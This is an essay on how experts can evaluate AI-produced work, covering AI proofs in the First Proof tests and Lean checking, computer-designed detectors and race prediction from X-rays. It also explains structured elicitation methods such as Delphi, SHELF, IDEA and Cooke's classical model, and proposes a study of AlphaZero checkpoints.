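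A referee's rejection is usually better evidence than an acceptance. For one rejected solution, the referees constructed a counterexample to a step in the proof, which anyone with the right training can check. An acceptance means only that two or three people looked for an error and didn't find one. But a rejected proof can still have a true conclusion. In another case, the referees debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that does not appear in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

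### Using machines to check the experts

AI systems can also catch errors that mathematicians miss. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026) describes how a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs read an AI-written document without noticing that its description of a standard construction was wrong. An AI then found a counterexample to the argument as written. He was able to correct the document, so the error wasn't fatal.

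He noticed that the AI had given a counterexample showing that the argument was false, rather than just reporting that it couldn't follow the argument. A counterexample is convincing whether an expert or a machine finds it, because the reader needs to trust only the check of the counterexample, which is often much shorter than the proof.

In July, when a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written counterexample to something else, he refused to read it and asked for a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. According to the same post, he got a reply four hours later saying that the AI model Fable had formalised it.

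Lean removes most of the need to trust a referee, but it is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that let an invalid proof of the theorem pass. Lean's developers have fixed it, and anyone can recheck an old proof in the corrected version, which is much easier than asking a referee to review a proof again without being influenced by their first opinion. People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says, but this is a smaller job than reading the whole proof, and experts are well suited to it.

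Experts who read AI proofs in the ordinary way are often right. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Xena, several mathematicians with early access to the argument checked it and said they believed it. Their verdict has held up. They examined one important proof with great care, whereas the judges of the first First Proof submissions had to assess many proofs in a few days.

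### Did mathematicians know which problems were hard?

People often infer how much a system understands from how hard its task seems to them. Before the AI systems tried the problems in the second First Proof test, the mathematicians who supplied them wrote down how difficult they had been, which allows a rough check on this inference. The table shows five problems whose difficulty they described fairly clearly.

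| Problem | Difficulty for the people who solved it | AI solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | Fairly easy once they understood the definition | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Random processes | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Serious effort over four to five months | 2 of 3 |

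The two problems that were easiest for the mathematicians were also easy for the AI systems, but the harder problems did not follow this pattern. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for the problem that had taken two mathematicians months, while no system made substantial progress on the one that had taken Guth about two weeks. Five problems are too few to measure a correlation, and the mathematicians were describing their own experience, not predicting what AI would do. Still, a mathematician's report that a problem took months is weak evidence that a system which solves it has understood something deep.

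Similarity to published work seems to matter more. Richard Schwartz, who solved a famous problem about paper Möbius bands after about four years of on-and-off work, supplied a variation on it. Solving the variation would require either a new idea or recognising that his published proof was relevant and translating it into a different setting. Schwartz wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

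Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Two of them reused his labels for parts of the argument without crediting him. Recognising which proof to adapt, and adapting it correctly, is still an achievement, but a reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper could have taken these solutions for original mathematics. Schwartz had said beforehand what would impress him, so the solutions' originality could be checked separately from their correctness.

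Some other solutions did contain new arguments. The successful proof about random processes used a different method from the human proof and reached a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless, though they thought the writing could be clearer. The experts could compare the AI's proof with the human one and say exactly where the arguments differed, which is much better evidence of novelty than their surprise would have been.

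### Detectors that looked strange

A computer-generated design can also look wrong to specialists and still perform well. Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers to measure tiny changes in the distances between mirrors when a distant event, such as a collision of black holes, slightly stretches space. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) had a computer search through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts for those with the best simulated sensitivity. Many of the results looked very unlike anything a person would design.

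In the simulations, the best designs outperformed the leading human plans for future detectors. According to the 2025 journal version of the study, they could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that those plans could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so that means seeing up to about 3.7 times as far. The physicists later worked out the ideas behind some of the designs, but the simulated gains do not depend on whether anyone can explain them.

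The simulation results resolve the specialists' doubts about the physics included in the simulation, but they do not show that engineers could build the detector or keep it running. Nobody has built one of these designs. A specialist who said "that looks wrong" might have been reacting to an unfamiliar layout, which the results show is no reason to reject the design, or to a practical difficulty that the simulation leaves out. One would have to ask the specialist to name a particular fault and then add it to the simulation to find out which.

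If physicists find a general idea in one of these designs, it may be a real discovery about detectors but not describe anything inside the search program. Similarly, Thompson's chess tablebase stored results but no plans.

### Information that radiologists could not see

One of the clearest cases of a network using information that experts did not know was there comes from medical imaging. In *Reading Race* (2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other medical images. Radiologists could see no sign of race in the images, but the networks predicted it accurately, even in X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Given one patient from a particular racial group and one from outside it, a network correctly picked out the patient from the group between 91% and 99%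 of the time, depending on the set of X-rays.

Researchers could check the networks' predictions of race against patients' records, but the records did not explain how the networks made them. Banerjee and colleagues tested obvious explanations, such as body size and the diseases each group tended to have, but these predicted race far less well than the images did. The networks could still predict race after the researchers heavily degraded the images. In 2024, William Lotter reported that differences in how hospitals take and process X-rays partly explain the predictions. He also found that correcting for these differences reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease in some groups of patients.

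In 2020, a radiologist listing what a network could learn from a chest X-ray would probably have included the heart, the lungs, and perhaps age and sex, but not race. A better interview would not have helped, because the radiologist did not know that a network could learn race from an X-ray. Researchers discovered this only because patients' records included race, so they could train a network to predict it. Like the interview, this method will miss anything a network relies on that appears neither in the records nor in any expert's vocabulary.

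The finding shows only that a network can be trained to predict race, not that a network trained for another task, such as detecting pneumonia, uses that information. The probes in AlphaZero have the same limitation. Lotter's correction goes further because it altered a diagnostic network's errors.

### Slower and weaker feedback than in games

Experts in most of these fields get fewer chances to learn from mistakes than chess experts do. The times below come from the cases above, except the chess time, which is typical of an engine on a home computer.

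| Verdict | How somebody can check it | Time needed | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move is good | Ask an engine | Seconds | The engine may be wrong |
| A physics answer is correct | Solve the problem separately | About a day for a specialist | The specialist may make an error |
| A proof is correct | Ask referees | Two days at First Proof | They may overlook a gap |
| A proof is correct | Formalise it in Lean | Four hours in one case | The formal statement may be the wrong one |
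| A research idea will work | Carry it out | About 100 hours, plus reviews | The result depends partly on who does the work |

Two days was unusually quick for the referees. Scientific American reports that refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. A chess player who checks 20 moves a day gets about 7,300 verdicts a year, while a mathematician who referees ten papers a year gets at most ten. The mathematician seldom hears more about a proof they approved unless somebody finds an error in it.

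A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem takes longer to produce than a chess engine's evaluation of a complicated position, but it is better evidence. So mathematicians may soon have better feedback about AI proofs than grandmasters have about AlphaZero's sacrifices, at least on whether a proof is correct. Researchers who judge ideas have to rely on checks that are slow and whose results are still partly a matter of opinion.

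Reviewers also see a biased selection of results. A chess engine can evaluate the moves a player rejected as well as the one they played, but nobody normally spends 100 hours on a research idea that reviewers have turned down. Reviewers can therefore learn that an idea they favoured failed, but may never learn that one they rejected would have worked. Si and colleagues avoided this bias by assigning ideas without regard to their scores, so ideas that raters disliked were as likely to be tried as those they praised.

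## How should expert judgments be collected and combined?

A remark such as "the sacrifice gives White good chances" is hard to score and impossible to average with anyone else's. In expert elicitation, a family of structured procedures for collecting and combining experts' judgments, researchers instead ask questions with numerical answers. For example, they could ask about a sacrifice by AlphaZero, "If AlphaZero plays 100 games against itself from this position, how many points will White score?" Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, so researchers can check later whether the experts knew how uncertain they were.

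These methods come from fields such as engineering, conservation and medicine. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that people use them when data are absent or uninformative and someone must make a critical decision. With AlphaZero, researchers could get the data by running the 100 games. Asking grandmasters first lets researchers test the grandmasters' judgment before relying on it for questions they can't settle by running games.

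### Delphi

Delphi is the oldest of the four main methods. Researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing it in the early 1950s. Experts fill in a questionnaire anonymously, so nobody can sway the others by talking the most. The organisers send everyone a summary, usually the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the median of the last answers becomes the group's verdict, even if some experts disagree with it.

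*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports an experiment in which students answered questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, saw a summary of the group's answers, and then answered again. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Seeing the summary therefore helped more often than it hurt, but the gains were small.

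Dalkey describes two forces on a student's second answer, one towards the group's median and a much weaker one towards the truth. The force towards the median made the answers converge more than their accuracy justified. In both rounds, a narrower spread of answers tended to mean a smaller error, but the error for a given spread was larger after the students had seen the summary. If ten grandmasters agree about a sacrifice after hearing each other's views, researchers should check how closely they agreed beforehand.

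Dalkey also asked students with extreme answers for their reasons and sent these to the group, but this did not improve accuracy. Sharing reasons may help chess players more, because a grandmaster can point to a line of moves that the others can check on a board, while a student's reason for a guess about telephones is usually another guess.

### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet and argue. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield, according to the SHELF website. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts, a trained facilitator and a dossier of the evidence, so that nobody relies only on what comes to mind first.

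Each expert first writes down privately the lowest and highest plausible values, which might be 35 and 80 points for the AlphaZero question. The expert then gives a median, say 60, such that the true score is equally likely to be above or below it. Next, the expert gives the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Asking for the range first makes people consider extreme results before they settle on a favourite number. If they chose that number first, it would pull their other answers towards it.

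The facilitator then reveals everyone's answers and asks the experts to explain their differences. Finally, the group agrees on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" would give after hearing the discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions, but they have to decide how much weight this observer would give to each argument.

O'Hagan warns against inviting anyone who will defer to another member of the panel. Such deference would be hard to avoid on a chess panel that included a former world champion. The Delphi method is better in this respect because participants are anonymous, though a grandmaster might still recognise a famous colleague's favourite arguments.

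### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines parts of both methods. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 experts from varied backgrounds. The experts research the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers under code names, discuss them with a facilitator, and answer privately again. The organisers average the second answers.

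To estimate a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Because experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers rescale every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 45 to 75 points, with a best guess of 60 points and 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives 40 to 80 points.

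In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. The true value was 0.14, but their first guesses averaged 10.16 because one expert guessed far higher than the others, who all guessed 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The discussion helped, but using the median of the first guesses, which was at most 0.50, would have achieved most of the improvement without it.

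Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a discussion to Delphi improves accuracy, while Dalkey found that talking face to face made groups' answers less accurate more often than not. One important difference is that groups in one of Dalkey's experiments had to reach a joint answer, while experts in IDEA discuss the question but still answer alone. The discussion in IDEA can therefore correct a misunderstanding of the question without forcing anyone to compromise.

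How researchers average the answers matters too. Suppose one expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for White's score are 5, 15 and 25 points, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. (An expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true score is below their 5% quantile.) Averaging the quantiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, so the combined forecast puts most of the probability where neither expert expects the score to be. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps substantial probability in both experts' ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging quantiles also leads to larger prediction errors. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against averaging quantiles, but they usually do it because it is quick and participants understand it.

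### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. To test this, the organisers also ask seed questions, which have answers that the experts don't know but the organisers know or will soon learn. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the scoring works.

An expert usually gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values for 10 seed questions should fall in these intervals about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times on average. Suppose the actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3.

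| Where the truth fell | Expected count (e) | Actual count (n) | n ln(n/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 5.375 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 2 | −1.622 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 2 | −1.622 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 5.375 |

The test statistic is twice the sum of the last column, or about 15.0. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The usual approximation, a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives about 0.002. Six of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have, so this expert is badly overconfident.

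Hanea and Nane discuss the same pattern and put its score at around 0.01, but their formula gives 0.0018. They also warn that the formula is a poor approximation with only ten questions. Here the approximation makes little difference, because the exact probabilities of all outcomes at least this extreme add up to 0.0015.

Small differences between good scores mean little. Counts must be whole numbers, so ten questions can't match the ideal split of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The best possible score is therefore 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 score 0.39, and Hanea and Nane consider experts with either score well calibrated. They treat scores below about 0.05 as cause for concern. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below that level.

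An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also gives higher scores to narrow ones. Its information score compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads the probability evenly over all plausible values. If those values run from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, while the wider 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and the organisers can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

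Suppose the overconfident expert always gives the narrower range, and a second expert has a calibration score of 0.83 but always gives the wider one. Their products are about 0.002 and 0.46, so the second expert gets more than 99% of the weight despite giving wider ranges, because the first expert's ranges miss the truth too often.

O'Hagan objects to asking for 5% and 95% quantiles because people find small probabilities hard to judge. In an exercise on his courses, some people gave a journey time they were 95% sure a taxi would not exceed, and others gave one they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small and did not consist of taxi drivers, but the result suggests that people often use "95%" to mean little more than "very likely". Cooke's method detects this problem, while SHELF tries to avoid it by using quartiles.

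### Does weighting by performance help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weighting did better in all but one, but the test favoured it because both methods were scored on the same seed questions that had been used to set the performance weights.

A fairer test used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result, then averaged over every way of making the split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. An earlier, smaller check by Robert Clemen was inconclusive, because performance weighting did better in 9 of his 14 studies and chance alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time.

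However, the 26 wins were counted on an index that multiplies calibration by information. On the unused questions, performance weighting had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weighting but about twice the information. Multiplying these figures gives a ratio of about 1.5, so performance weighting won because its ranges were narrower, even though they were less well calibrated. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence could reasonably choose equal weights from the same results.

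Performance weighting has also done well at predicting the true values. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reuse the same few hundred seed questions in different combinations, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

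A deeper objection is that all these tests measure performance on seed questions, which O'Hagan points out does not show who is best at the questions for which people needed experts. Hanea and Nane say seeds should have exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They mention two studies in which people who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Similarly, a grandmaster who is well calibrated about endgames might be overconfident about what a network represents.

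For studies of AI, it seems best to use equal weights for the main result and report the performance-weighted result next to it. If the two differ substantially, the conclusion depends on how far readers trust the seed questions. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found little or no empirical evidence for choosing between the methods as a whole, so a strong preference for any of them would be hard to justify.

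### When 70% agreement means almost nothing

Researchers who collect simple verdicts, such as "good move" or "bad move", often report how frequently the judges agree. Suppose two commentators judge the same 100 moves. Each calls 80 good, and they give the same verdict on 70.

| | Second commentator: good | Second commentator: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First commentator: good | 65 | 15 |
| First commentator: bad | 15 | 5 |

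Agreement on 70% of moves sounds respectable. But if each commentator had chosen 80 moves to praise at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 moves, the 95% range for kappa here is roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so these verdicts give no good evidence that the commentators respond to the same features of a move. Of the 20 moves that the first commentator called bad, the second called 5 bad, one more than the 4 expected by chance.

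Kappa is low here partly because both commentators call so many moves good. If each had called 50 moves good and still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.4. A set with many bad moves is therefore a better test, though even a kappa of 1 would establish reliability but not validity.

### How much is praise worth?

Suppose that a commentator praises 90% of good moves and 60% of bad ones. These rates are invented, as nobody seems to have measured them for grandmasters and AlphaZero. If we start out 70% sure that a move is good, praise raises this to

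0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 78%

The commentator praises nearly all good moves but often praises bad ones too, so we learn little from the praise. Criticism is much more informative. The commentator criticises only 10% of good moves but 40% of bad ones, so a criticism lowers our belief that the move is good from 70% to 37%.

A second commentator with the same rates would raise the 78% to 84% if the two made errors independently. If they tend to make the same errors, the second opinion adds less, and possibly nothing.

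To measure these rates, researchers need to show commentators moves that the researchers already know are bad. Forty bad moves would be enough for a rough estimate. If the commentator praised 24 of them (60%), the 95% range for the true rate would be about 45% to 75%. Praise would then raise the 70% belief that a move is good to between 74% and 82%, if commentators do praise 90% of good moves.

### A study of what a chess program has learned

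Researchers could combine these methods to repeat Kramnik's comparison of AlphaZero's checkpoints more rigorously. Nobody appears to have run such a study. Some of its parts are well established, and others are new proposals.

| Part of the study | What it helps to prevent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hide who played and who won | Judging a move by its source or result | Established: reviewers in the studies of AI research ideas and proofs did not know who had produced the work |
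| Shuffle the checkpoints and compare some with themselves | Seeing progress because one expects it | New proposal |
| Add weak and random moves | Giving praise to everything | Established idea of foils, newly applied to AlphaZero |
| Collect private answers before any discussion | Deferring to a famous colleague | Established: SHELF and IDEA |
| Use tablebase positions as seeds | Trusting overconfident judges | Seeds from Cooke's model; tablebases are a new proposal |
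| Predict play in unseen positions | Explanations that would fit any move | Adapted from the puzzle tests that Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters |

Each checkpoint should play the same strong opponent from the same starting positions, rather than the other checkpoint, because removing the names would not hide a one-sided result between the two. The grandmasters should see short extracts, with shuffled labels, that end before either side is clearly winning. As a control, both extracts should come from the same checkpoint in perhaps a fifth of the comparisons.

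The foils should vary in difficulty. Random legal moves often just lose a piece, so they catch only judges who are inattentive or who praise anything that supposedly comes from a machine. The set also needs more tempting weak moves, such as those that club players often choose but that a strong engine rates as losing. It should include excellent moves by humans too, because otherwise a judge could do well by praising whatever looks strange.

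For seed questions, researchers could pick 100 endings that a tablebase shows to be won and ask, "In how many of these will this checkpoint's first move keep the win?" They can find the exact answer in advance by running the checkpoint and checking each move against the tablebase. The answer is a number out of 100, so the question can have the same format as the main questions. But the main questions will mostly concern middlegames, so some seeds should be middlegame questions about the checkpoint's behaviour that the researchers have already answered by running it.

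Kramnik gave his views before seeing the other measurements, and the grandmasters in the new study should do the same. Each should also turn their description into predictions. Kramnik thought the version after 128,000 training steps was much better than the earlier version at judging which attacks would succeed. A grandmaster who agrees might predict that the earlier version will start an unsound attack in 60 of 100 new positions and the later version in 25. If the real figures are 58 and 55, the description is wrong, even if it seemed to fit the games.

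For comparison, a second group of equally strong players who have seen none of the games should make the same predictions. Players in both groups should answer privately, discuss their answers only within their own group, and then answer again. The researchers should publish both rounds. Greater accuracy in the second round would show that the discussion had helped, while greater agreement without greater accuracy would match Dalkey's finding.

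Even accurate predictions would leave the program's reasons open, so researchers would still need interventions inside its network to test those.

### Costs and scarce experts

Structured elicitation takes a lot of experts' time. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Hanea and Nane want at least 15 seed questions in a study with up to 35 questions of interest. Under that daily limit, 15 seed questions and 20 questions of interest would take each player about two days, not counting any judgments of individual moves. O'Hagan describes a SHELF workshop on the health of elderly people where preparation took the whole morning and five experts produced three probability distributions in the day. Preparing an IDEA study takes two weeks to four months, and collecting the answers takes another two to six weeks.

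Elite players are also few and busy. Fortunately, adding more of them may not help much if they make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation r, then n experts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, four grandmasters are worth 1.6 independent experts and twenty are worth only 1.9. It would be better to spend the money on people whose errors are likely to differ, such as a correspondence player who works with engines every day, a composer of chess problems or a programmer who builds engines.

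The most famous player may not be the best judge. Hemming and colleagues report that experience, publications and recommendations from colleagues are very poor guides to how well someone will do in an elicitation. Chess is partly an exception, because higher-rated players evaluated positions more accurately in the five-second test, though that test did not ask them to explain or predict a machine's play. An inexpensive first step would be to give the seed questions online to a few hundred strong players, then invite those who do well to the longer study. They should answer new seed questions in that study, since some of the best scores on the first set will have been lucky.

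Organisers can also ask fewer questions. O'Hagan describes a method in which they first make a rough estimate of every quantity, then vary each one to see whether the conclusion changes. They ask the experts only about the quantities that change it. In the chess study, experts would not need to spend an hour on how often a checkpoint castles early if no plausible answer would change anyone's view of its grasp of king safety.

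### When there is no right answer to check against

A tablebase or a match can't settle whether a research idea is deep or whether a chess plan shows "a human sense of danger", but researchers can often test a prediction that follows from such a claim. For example, a program with a sense of danger should turn down material more often when its king is exposed than when its king is safe and the position is otherwise equally good. The expert who makes the claim should predict the size of the difference before anyone measures it.

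If the answer won't be known until later, experts can record their forecasts now. For example, specialists who think an AI-written research idea is promising could each give a probability that it will beat the best existing method within a year. Someone also has to test a random sample of the ideas the specialists consider hopeless.

Hemming and colleagues suggest testing experts with carefully designed questions when nobody can check their answers to the real ones. Good answers show that an expert can judge similar things and express uncertainty sensibly. For judgments about proofs, the test could mix correct arguments with ones that contain known but well-hidden errors. A referee who misses half of the planted errors may still be right about a new proof, but their approval should count for less.

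Where even this is impossible, researchers should report the disagreement instead of hiding it in an average. If five grandmasters give a 10% chance that a plan reflects one general idea and five give it 90%, an average of 50% would describe nobody's opinion. Soares and colleagues warn that methods that aim for consensus may be unsuitable for measuring how uncertain experts are. It would be more useful to publish all ten answers with their reasons and ask each side what observation would change its mind. If nobody can name one, asking more grandmasters won't settle the question, and the researchers should reword the claim until some result could count against it.
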